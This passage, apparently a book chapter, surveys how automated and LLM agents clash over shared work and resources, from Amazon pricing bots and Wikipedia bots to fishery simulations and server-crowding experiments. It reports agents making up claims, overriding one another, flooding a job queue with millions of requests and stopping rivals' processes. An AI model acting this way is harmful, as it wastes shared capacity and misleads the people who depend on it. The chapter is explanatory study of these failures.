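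### The book that cost $23 million

In spring 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, watched the prices rise and worked out that each seller was using a program that set its price based on the other's (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

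Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If bordeebook's price at the start of a cycle is *b*, its price at the end is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* ≈ 1.268 × *b*

Each cycle therefore raised the price by about 27%, and it doubled roughly every three days. One evening bordeebook asked $3,536,675.57. Eight cycles later, on April 18, its price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both programs had continued unchanged, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak in 51 days.

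Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price is fixed. Eisen presumes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy and was counting on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. To fill an order, it would have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed to charge well above profnath's price. Against a rival price fixed at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and neither price would have changed again. But when each program responds to the other's price, prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1. If bordeebook's markup had been less than 0.17%, prices would have slowly fallen.

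Each program responded to the other's price, so neither was strictly indifferent, and undercutting a rival is ordinary competition. But neither took into account that the other's price came from a program that would respond in turn. An independent learner makes the same mistake when it treats another learner as a fixed part of its surroundings. The sellers could have corrected their programs' mistake without communicating. Eisen points out that neither program had a built-in sanity check on its prices, and a simple ceiling would have stopped the rise. It continued until a person noticed, as Fortune (2020) also recounts.

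### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has a much larger record of programs changing one another's work. Volunteers run bots that do routine editing, such as fixing links and removing vandalism, and the site keeps every version of every page. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2016) studied 1,549 bots on 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. It counted reverts, which are edits that undo another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

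Over those ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meant bots can end up in continuous disagreement, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate them. If that were right, it would be strong evidence that agents clash when nobody coordinates them.

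Bots make far more edits than people, which makes the comparison between them less alarming. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts of other bots made up 0.2% of bots' edits on English Wikipedia, while the equivalent share for people was 7.9%. They also said that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined why bots revert one another. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another on seven language editions up to the end of 2016, 561,936 of them in articles. They read the histories and discussions behind a selection of cases, then sorted the rest using the short summaries that bots leave with their edits and checked random samples by hand. Two kinds of link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts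 in articles.

The press had reported one of their cases as an example of bots fighting. In February 2009, someone renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, adding spaces around the dash in the title. An old page that redirected to the article now led to a second redirect, so a bot named Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Seven months later someone else took the spaces out, and a bot named DarknessBot pointed the old page back to the original title, which counts as a revert. Yet the two bots ran the same code for the same purpose, and it made no difference which of them reached the page first. Similarly, a bot named Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days in 2013, with the community's approval, because a new central database had made the links in those edits redundant.

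The timing of the reverts also suggests maintenance. Geiger and Halfaker found that half of the reverts in articles undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, and that in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on that article. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that 46% of the bot pairs with any reverts on English Wikipedia had reverted each other at least once, but they counted each pair's reverts across the whole encyclopedia, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. Two link-fixing bots that work through thousands of articles will each undo some of the other's edits without ever reverting back and forth on the same article.

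Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts in articles were real contests over content, and at most 4%. These figures have some weaknesses. The share may have been higher in the early years, because the move to the central database increased the number of routine reverts after the first study's period had ended, from 13,512 in English articles in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013. Edit summaries can also misdescribe edits. Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, though he and Geiger published their data and code for others to check. The original claim still fails, because link maintenance made up most of the reverts in the earlier data too.

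The few real contests between bots show how indifference can do harm. FrescoBot shortened links that contained the same text twice, while Mathbot, which updated lists of mathematical topics every day, always wrote its links in the long form. They undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, when someone noticed and Mathbot's developer changed the code. In 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. The two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, and CyberBot II continued to state in its summaries that it was rescuing sources.

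These cases are not conflict if judged by the bots' aims. FrescoBot would have shortened the same links if a person had typed them, and it would have gained nothing by hindering Mathbot. Geiger and Halfaker do call these cases conflict, because the bots' programming led them to make opposing edits.

However, the low rate of contests comes from bots that people coordinate, so it doesn't show how often uncoordinated agents would clash. On English Wikipedia, a committee must approve each bot for a specific task, operators must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Wikipedians had already noticed and settled every contest that Geiger and Halfaker found.

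### Building a game together

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, which follow fixed rules, LLM agents can notice one another and adjust, so Anthropic tested what they do when their work overlaps. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository.

In a project of this kind, an agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main version. If two agents have changed the same passage in different ways, someone must reconcile the changes before both can be merged. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much each agent worked in files that others had written.

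Its score for this, called code sharing, is an average of the proportion of each file that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files in which the agent wrote more of the code. An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.17. Because of the weighting, an occasional small repair to someone else's file barely raises the score. If the agent had written only 5% of the second file, it would score less than 0.05.

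| Model, oldest first | Pull requests | Where the median agent worked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 876 opened by 80 agents, few merged | In the same files as others |
| Opus 4.6 | 980 opened by 80 agents, few merged | In the same files as others |
| Opus 4.8 | Most merged | Almost entirely in its own files |
| Mythos Preview | Most merged | Almost entirely in its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | More often in shared files |

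The share of requests that were merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. Their agents often submitted conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts, but in Anthropic's view they did so by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its requests while also sharing files, though its sharing was high only compared with the other models.

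Changing the instructions made little difference. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had one agent act as chief executive and assign the work. In every case the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and speeds unsuited to people. Anthropic attributes this to the models' lack of taste in games. Since every group failed, the results can't show whether agents that kept apart built a worse game than agents that shared files.

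Working in separate files also doesn't make agents independent. If one agent writes a game's shop to take payment in "coins" and another writes the player's purse to hold "gold", the files merge without a conflict, but the player can't buy anything. The game has to run as one program, so each agent's work affects the value of the others' work, and the condition for harmless indifference isn't met.

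### Keeping apart without a forum

Agents that worked in separate files could have been ignoring one another or taking care to stay out of one another's way. An agent that leaves a file alone because it read on the forum that a colleague is writing the combat system there is responding to that colleague. An agent that starts a new file out of habit would do the same with nobody else there. Both get a low score for code sharing. Every group had a forum, so there is no group without one for comparison.

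An early version of the experiment suggests that agents would not spread out across the work by chance. When 30 agents built on the same model came online at once, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. Without messages, they would probably start on the same part of the game unless something else distinguished them. If they started at different times, the shared code might be enough, because later agents could see which files existed and who had written them.

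*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with and without a way to exchange messages, which the game experiment did not do, although the tasks were different. Each agent served its own simulated user. The 77 scenarios used five frontier models and covered four settings, in which the agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for getting code into a release. For comparison, a single agent served all the users at once.

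Without messages, the teams collapsed completely in two of the four settings, and even with messages they did worse than the single agent in all four. In the setting with group orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams. Some agents stalled as their team grew, some overrode one another's actions, and some made up claims. The agents' users wanted different things, so missing messages can't explain the whole gap between the teams and the single agent. But the comparison between teams with and without messages suggests that agents who can't communicate don't reliably avoid interfering with one another.

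The tasks help explain the difference from the game. A large program has many files, so each agent can take some for itself. A computing budget or a group order is shared unless someone divides it, so an agent that considers only its own user still spends shared money or changes a shared order. People already use agents for group orders. Paliskara and colleagues mention a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add items to the same cart.

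## Crowding and overuse of shared resources

When agents share a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, whatever one of them uses is unavailable to the rest. The effect of overuse depends on the kind of resource. A stock, such as the fish in a lake, regrows from what its users leave behind, so overuse today means less tomorrow. A capacity, such as the number of jobs a server can run in an hour, doesn't depend on past use. An unused hour is lost, however, and if too many jobs arrive at once, the server rejects some or slows down for everyone. Reid and colleagues treat both as one kind of failure, and their examples include water in a reservoir (a stock) and room on a transmission line (a capacity). But the remedies differ, because users of a stock have to take less in total, while users of a capacity may only need to spread out their use.

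### The commons dilemma

The hourly quota created a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. A social dilemma over a shared stock is called a commons dilemma, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons.

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each fisher catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so they can do this forever.

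If one of them catches 20 tons, the total catch is 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to only 80. To refill the lake, the five must limit themselves to 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy fisher catches 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16 instead of 20. The group loses 10 tons overall, even though the greedy fisher gains 6.

If all five catch 20, the lake is empty after a month. Each has 20 tons and could have had 120 over a year.

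How much a selfish fisher should take depends on what it expects the others to do. If the other four take 10 tons each and it takes the remaining 60, it ends the year with 60 tons, half of the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 a month. But if it expects the others to empty the lake this month, any fish it leaves will be lost anyway, so it should take as much as it can. The problem is partly one of trust, as in the stag hunt, and fishers who can't talk have to guess what the others will take.

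### Five agents on one lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) turned this lake into a test for LLM agents, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. Each month, five agents running on the same model privately choose how much to catch. The simulator carries out all five choices at once and shows every agent what each one caught. The agents then talk freely before the fish reproduce. A run lasts 12 months, but fishing ends for good if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories that pollute a river. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation.

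The most that the group can take in month *t* without shrinking the stock is

*f*(*t*) = max{*x* : 2 × (*h*(*t*) − *x*) ≥ *h*(*t*)}

where *h*(*t*) is the current stock. This comes to half the stock.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each scenario. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept the resource alive for the full year. GPT-4o did so in eight of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one.

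Many of those failures happened before the agents could talk. The game's first conversation comes after the first harvest, and by then groups running on several models had already exhausted the resource. Those running on Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Haiku, for example, took all 100 units in the first month of every run.

To measure the effect of talk more directly, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had survived most often. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22% (the paper's introduction says 21%). This percentage is based on how often agents harvested more than the sustainable amount, not on the number of fish. It also comes only from models that could use conversation to save the resource. For the weaker models, talk that began after the first harvest could make little difference.

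Greed doesn't seem to be the main cause of overuse. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models how much to harvest in a separate test without group interaction, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Survival increased by four months on average when the agents' memory included one added sentence that gave the sustainable limit and explained that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. A designer can supply this information without letting the agents communicate, and it covers much of what they would otherwise have to work out in conversation.

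A truly greedy agent is a separate problem. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% of runs to 33%, even though the original four could argue with it. Similarly, Reid and colleagues warn that if one firm tells its agents to respect a shared resource, other firms' agents will soon take what the first firm's agents leave.

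### What newer models do

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. The same models survived as in the original study. DeepSeek-V3, then a new model, also lasted the full year in every run. The study didn't repeat the test without communication, so it isn't evidence for or against the 22% figure.

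Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the fishing scenario, in which agents shared a house and had to remove trash as it piled up. The arithmetic was the same, but nearly all of the models kept the house livable for 12 months, including GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in its first month. A result from one such scenario is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat another shared resource, such as a disk.

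Agents can also preserve a shared resource but underuse it. GPT-4o's agents kept the lake's stock from collapsing in all three runs but caught only 59% of the fish they could have.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how newer models behave when they cannot communicate. In its experiment, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 acted as households that had surplus electricity by day and a shortage at night. Each could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, draw on the reserve or cut its own demand. The agents could not exchange messages or see one another's contributions and withdrawals, and they were told to keep their own electricity on. The reserve regrew fastest when half full and more slowly when nearly empty or nearly full.

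Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only how fast the reserve regrew. All three models preserved the reserve when the agents' combined needs were no greater than its fastest rate of regrowth, but overdrew it when those needs were 10% or 20% greater. In the 20% case, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the most the reserve could replace. By rounds five to seven, the reserve had fallen below its most productive level, so the same agents got worse service later.

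Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested households would do if each valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. Such households would have sustained the reserve, because each would need it later. The models behaved more like households that cared much less about the future, so rational selfishness alone doesn't explain the overuse. The agents harmed themselves, and preventing this wouldn't have required giving them a stronger reason to care about one another.

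Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found that outcomes also depended on scarcity in a fishery where agents could talk. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish a round to avoid starving. When the lake could supply 50 units and the group needed 35, groups built on eight newer models got through 12 rounds without a starvation in 52.5% of runs. When the lake shrank until supply over the whole run only just matched need, they did so in 5%. In a third version, the lake could not feed everyone, and no group managed it.

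Most of the models in these two studies are small or mid-priced, not the strongest of 2026, so the best current models may do better. Still, nearly half of Rehm's groups had at least one starvation or an early collapse, even though the agents could talk freely and there was a surplus of fish.

Prompting can make up for some of what agents lose when they can't communicate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without its discussion phase and compared two ways of telling agents to reason. Agents that tried to predict one another reached a total gain of 207, compared with 400 for agents that worked out a division of the resource from the shared situation and their own publicly known role. Yuan and colleagues devised the second method, which requires roles that every agent knows.

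### El Farol, the minority game and the capacity ratio

Economists usually introduce the capacity problem with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. On Thursday nights, when the bar has music, a hundred people decide separately whether to go, and they enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 do. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd. In Arthur's simulations, people used many different forecasting rules and switched to whichever had worked lately, and attendance varied around 60.

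Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win, so at most three of seven agents can win a round. In later simulations, agents with too few distinct strategies between them herded onto the same side, which left the sides more unequal than if everyone had tossed a coin.

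The difficulty of such a problem depends partly on the capacity ratio, which is the number of agents a resource can serve at once divided by the number that may want it. The El Farol problem has a ratio of about 0.6. Seven electric cars sharing two charging points have a ratio of 2/7, or about 0.29.

Suppose each car tries to charge with probability 2/7, independently of the others. On average two arrive, which is exactly right. The probability that *k* arrive is

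*P*(*k*) = (7 choose *k*) × (2/7)^*k* × (5/7)^(7 − *k*)

| Cars that arrive | Share of rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | Both points idle |
| One | 27% | One point idle |
| Two | 32% | Full use |
| Three or more | 32% | Overload |

Even when the average number of arrivals is right, the charging points are overloaded in about a third of rounds. They serve an average of 1.54 cars a round if two cars can still charge during an overload, but 0.90 if an overload blocks everyone.

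Identical cars that follow a fixed rule do worse, because given the same information they all go or all stay. If the rule is to go whenever the points were empty last time, all seven arrive every second round and none arrive in between. Randomness doesn't help if one weighted coin decides for all seven. If the coin sends them with probability 2/7, the average number of arrivals is still two, and overload is even a little rarer, at 29% of rounds. But the points are empty in the other 71%, and the average number of cars served is at most 0.57 per round.

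Taking turns would serve two cars every round. But it requires an order that every car knows, and identical cars have nothing to base one on.

### Five levels of sophistication

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents on a shared resource with a capacity of one to six. He used small, old language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, reasoning that cars and medical devices may run models of this size without a reliable connection.

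Each model received a list of digits showing how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and assigned probabilities to the next digit, without reasoning about the resource in words. Outside code added up the probabilities of every number within capacity to get the forecast probability that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent had a disposition, a number between 0 and 1, that set how far it followed or opposed this forecast, and a weighted coin toss decided whether it tried to use the resource. If demand stayed within capacity, agents that tried gained a point and the rest lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

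Johnson compared five levels of agent sophistication. At the first, the agents were identical and each tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity ratio, as in the charging example. At the second, agents also learned by adjusting their dispositions after wins and losses. At the third, agents used different models but did not learn, and the fourth added learning. At the fifth, agents could also sense others with similar dispositions and form groups with them.

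At low capacity ratios, the first level had the fewest overloads and the second had the most. At high ratios, the fourth and fifth had the fewest, with almost none. The order changed at a ratio of about 0.5 in groups of seven, 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that sophistication usually hurts when a resource is scarce and helps when it is plentiful.

Grouping reduced overload when the resource was scarce, by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of two. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Three agents acting together cause a smaller surge than seven, but they still overload a resource that serves only two. When capacity was larger, grouping made overload slightly more common.

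Johnson's simplest agents performed well under scarcity because he set their probability to the capacity ratio. This in effect gave them information about capacity and the number of agents that the more sophisticated agents lacked. The headline conclusion is weaker as a result, because the comparison doesn't show that a simple agent would find the right probability by itself.

The measure also counts overloads but not idle capacity. With five places for seven agents, an average of five agents try to use the resource at the first level, which overloads it in 36% of rounds by the formula above. The group-forming agents kept sending only three or four, so they rarely overloaded the resource but often left places empty.

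Johnson also programmed the mechanism by which agents join, stay loyal to or leave a group, and he says it is an open question whether real devices would develop anything similar. Under his scoring, an agent wins an overloaded round by staying away from the resource. At a capacity of one, grouped agents of one disposition won 84% of rounds while the resource overloaded in about 92%, so their high win rate does not show that they seized the resource.

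### Nine jobs and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used current models that could read a description of their situation. Sixteen agents each had one job, and in every round each chose server A, server B or waiting. They couldn't exchange messages, and each was instructed to complete its own job.

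In a first test, server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so 16 agents with one job each could have finished in two rounds if they had split up well. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had received and rejected. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents went to A, the ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. Seeing the counts had made the agents switch together, much as a shared forecast would at El Farol.

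The main tests added a breakdown in which server A was down for two rounds and then recovered. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still showed A as unavailable. Agents running on Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in the 1,152 decisions they made after it recovered, whether they had only their basic instructions or also a reminder of rules already in them. Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents a more detailed status report and added 69 words to the prompt explaining that A could recover. With these changes, 99% of Haiku's choices went to A, which became crowded, and most groups left B idle.

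The clearest result comes from a fixed starting point. Code played the opening rounds, leaving nine jobs and one decision each. All nine agents read that a request had just succeeded at A. If *m* of them choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

*C*(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

Seven at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. All nine at A complete six.

Haiku, Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all of their requests to A and completed six jobs or barely more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead overused B, the smaller server, sending it about two thirds of its requests, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

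The agents would have done better than this by reasoning selfishly. If the other eight agents are at A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of completing a job there but is certain to complete one at B. In equilibrium, each agent would choose A with probability 0.81, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. If all nine choose independently with the same probability, the highest average they can reach is 7.40 jobs, when that probability is 0.74. The agents hadn't been told that nine jobs were left, but giving them this number didn't solve the problem, as Haiku still chose A every time.

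Ezaki and colleagues then put a number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in another each had a different one.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
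| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The entries are average jobs completed out of a possible eight. The two conditions with numbers used identical prompts, grouped differently. Sol chose A almost equally often in both, 160 and 158 times out of 216, but with different numbers it spread those choices within each group. It seems to have invented a rule for doing this, since in an earlier test with different numbers it never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually did when it was higher. Haiku and Luna had the same opportunity but made almost no use of it.

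Crowding of this kind doesn't always waste work. A could take all the jobs when only six were pending, and it could finish everything by the deadline when the nine agents had two rounds left instead of one. No work was lost in either case, even though Haiku still sent every request to A.

### When asking for more pays

Haiku's agents crowded A even though they would have gained by leaving it. In other settings, an agent that wants to finish its own job does have a reason to add to the crowding.

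Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server that could supply 20 units of computing power. Each agent asked for between 2 and 8 units a round. If the total was 20 or less, everyone got what they had asked for. If it was more, the server scaled every request down:

units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

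If each of the five agents asks for 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one then asks for 8, the total requested rises to 24, and that agent gets about 5.6 while the others get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2. Whatever the others ask for, an agent gets the most by asking for 8, so in terms of computing power alone this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Huang and colleagues gave the agents two goals, good work and staying within the limit, and varied which came first. Agents overused the resource less when the limit came first or the order was left open than when their own work came first. None of the three versions eliminated overuse, even though the agents saw a report on allocations after each round. Some agents never reduced their requests and left it to others to do so. The test was short, with five rounds and three repetitions per version, but it shows that asking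 agents to be considerate isn't a reliable substitute for changing what they gain by requesting more.

Anthropic observed a more extreme version when it had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate. The agents soon installed background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. These numbers don't measure wasted capacity, which depends on how many jobs the queue could have taken.

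Anthropic presents this as a failure caused by conformity, in which agents running on the same model all chose the same tactic. Incentives explain it at least as well. A request takes the sender almost no effort, and an agent that checks once a minute will rarely find a free slot if others check 30 times a second. Agents with nothing in common would have the same reason to speed up. Sharing a model probably made the flood of requests start sooner, because no agent had to learn the tactic from another. Standard remedies for such floods include quotas and random waiting times.

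### Why similarity can do damage without hostility

This overuse could all have happened without any agent trying to hinder another. Haiku's agents fit the definition of indifference, since they chose A whether or not they knew how many others were waiting. Huang and colleagues' agents competed for computing power rather than against a target. But most of these experiments gave agents no way to attack one another, so they can't show whether scarcity would have led agents to attack if they could.

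Anthropic argues that copies of one model act alike because only their context and the software around them can differ. In one of its experiments, each agent in a group had to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could talk to one another first.

Being alike harms a group only when its members need to do different things. Yuan and colleagues isolated this case with two agents and eight balls on a table. An agent could take a ball only if the other hadn't chosen it in the same step. With the model's randomness turned off, the pair never finished a game, because both agents chose the same ball, saw the collision, revised their plans in the same way and collided again. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower didn't help, because the agents couldn't tell from the names which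 balls each should take.

Turning up the randomness helps only so much. Two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities can avoid each other at most seven times in eight when there are eight balls, and only half the time when two are left. Trying to predict the other agent worked better than nothing, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. (Similarity is an advantage when agents must make the same choice, and there the same predictions were over 90% accurate.)

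Similar agents also make the same mistakes, and a stock can recover more easily from one mistake than from five at once. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, the five GPT-4o-mini agents each took an equal share of the whole stock, 20 tons, in the first month and emptied the lake. If only one had taken 20 tons and the other four had taken 10, the stock would have grown back to 80 tons. When one GPT-4o-mini agent was placed among four running on DeepSeek-V3, the group lasted the full year in every run. Conversation helped, because the DeepSeek agents persuaded the GPT-4o-mini agent to take less. With GPT-4-turbo in place of DeepSeek-V3, the fishery collapsed within about four months.

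Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and developers. That variation should reduce crowding, but using several models doesn't guarantee variety. In Ezaki and colleagues' test, four models from two rival companies read the same evidence and nearly always chose the same server. A mixed group would presumably have crowded that server too.

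## Fights over scarce resources

Most of the agents in the crowding experiments could only decide how much to take. On the shared server, the index agent and the invoice agent could also stop each other's processes and use the memory this freed. Whether this benefits the attacker depends on how much memory the rival was using, how long the rival stays stopped, and what the attacker loses by attacking.

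### When attacking pays better than collecting

Suppose *n* agents share equally whatever appears, at a total rate of *r* items per step. An attack takes *k* steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and keeps one rival away for *T* steps. If the remaining agents can still collect everything that appears, each one's share rises from *r*/*n* to *r*/(*n* − 1) while the rival is away. The attack pays if

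*T* × (*r*/(*n* − 1) − *r*/*n*) > *k* × *r*/*n*

which simplifies to *T* > *k* × (*n* − 1).

If an attack takes 5 steps and keeps a rival away for 15, it is worthwhile with two agents because the rival is away for longer than the attack takes. With five agents, the same attack is not worthwhile. The rival would have to stay away for more than 20 steps, because only the attacker spends time on the attack, while the three bystanders get three quarters of what the rival leaves behind.

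When items appear faster than all the agents together can collect them, no agent has a reason to attack, because removing a rival adds nothing to anyone's share. But once items are scarce enough for the agents left after an attack to collect them all, *r* drops out of the condition. Further scarcity then reduces what the attacker gains and what it gives up in the same proportion, so attacking becomes no more worthwhile. Extreme scarcity has to matter for some other reason, such as an agent needing a minimum amount to keep running.

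This calculation leaves out the chance that the rival fights back.

### The hawk-dove calculation

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the hawk-dove game in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests without serious injury. Two agents meet over a prize worth *V*. A hawk always fights for it, while a dove shares with another dove and gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win *V* or lose *F* through injury, so each averages (*V* − *F*)/2.

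Let *p* be the share of agents that play hawk. The average payoffs are

hawk: *p* × (*V* − *F*)/2 + (1 − *p*) × *V*

dove: (1 − *p*) × *V*/2

If *V* is greater than *F*, hawks always earn more, and everyone fights. If *F* is greater than *V*, hawks and doves earn the same when the share of hawks, *p*, equals *V*/*F*. Hawks earn less than doves above that share, because they meet each other more often, and more than doves below it, so the population returns to *V*/*F*.

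When the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 10, 20% of agents play hawk. Both agents are hawks in 4% of meetings (0.2 × 0.2), and each agent averages 0.8. If all of them shared, each would average 1, and injuries account for the 0.2 difference.

Doubling the injury cost to 20 halves the share of hawks to 10%, and fights fall to 1% of meetings. Each fight is more dangerous, but fights do less damage in total, and the average payoff rises to 0.9. A more valuable prize makes fights more common. With a prize of 8 and an injury cost of 10, 80% play hawk and 64% of meetings are fights. The average payoff is again 0.8, although the prize is four times as valuable.

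The graphics-processor game from the opening section has a prize of 4 and an injury penalty of 6. Each agent therefore seizes the processor with probability two thirds, and 44% of meetings are fights. The agents average 0.67 each, but would get 2 each if they shared.

For software, *F* could be very small. An agent that stops a rival's process from an administrator account may risk only a few seconds of its own time, and if *F* falls below *V*, no agent holds back. The effect of scarcity is less certain. A shortage raises *V* by making each unit more valuable to an agent that badly needs it, but it may also lower *V* by leaving less to win.

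### The owner keeps it

In 1976 Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed contests in which the two sides differ in some way that both can see, such as who arrived first. Under the rule "the owner keeps it", the first to arrive is prepared to fight for the prize and the latecomer gives way. Two agents that follow this rule never fight, even though they exchange no messages. If each arrives first half the time, they average 1 each, as much as they would from sharing.

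With the original numbers, neither agent can gain by breaking the rule. An owner whose rival will give way gets 2 by standing firm and only 1 by offering to share. A latecomer whose rival will fight gets 0 by leaving and averages −4 by fighting.

The rule can also spread through a population in which 20% play hawk. An agent that follows the rule averages 0.8 against that population, the same as everyone else. But it averages 1 against another agent that follows the rule, while members of the original population average only 0.2 against such an agent.

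The opposite rule, in which the newcomer takes the resource, passes the same tests. But an agent that defends what it owns will fight one that takes what it finds whenever the defender arrived first.

The rule also fails if ownership is unclear. On the server, two jobs may start in the same second, or one agent may count ownership from when it reserved the disk and the other from when it first wrote to the disk. Suppose both agents believe they are the owner in a share *e* of meetings, and the rule works in the rest. The average payoff is then 1 − 5*e*. At *e* = 4%, fights are as common as they were without the rule.

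If double claims are common enough, even an agent that sincerely believes it owns the resource should stop defending its claim. Its rival will fight with probability 2*e*/(1 + *e*). Once *e* exceeds one ninth, this probability exceeds 20%, and offering to share earns more than defending the claim. Software can prevent many double claims by recording ownership, for example with a lock.

Unequal strength is another way for the rule to fail. If a latecomer wins a fight with probability *w*, it averages *w* × *V* − (1 − *w*) × *F* by attacking. This is above zero when

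*w* > *F*/(*V* + *F*)

With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 10, the latecomer must win more than 83% of fights to gain from fighting on average. With a prize of 8, it must win only 56%, so a more valuable prize means the latecomer needs less of an advantage to challenge the owner. An agent with administrator rights would beat one without them nearly every time. If both agents can see which is stronger, the weaker one can give way without a fight, but fights return when each overestimates its own chances.

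### Agents that learned to shoot

In the hawk-dove game, any agent can fight by making a single choice. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied agents that first had to learn how to fight. The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks as independent learners that could not send messages.

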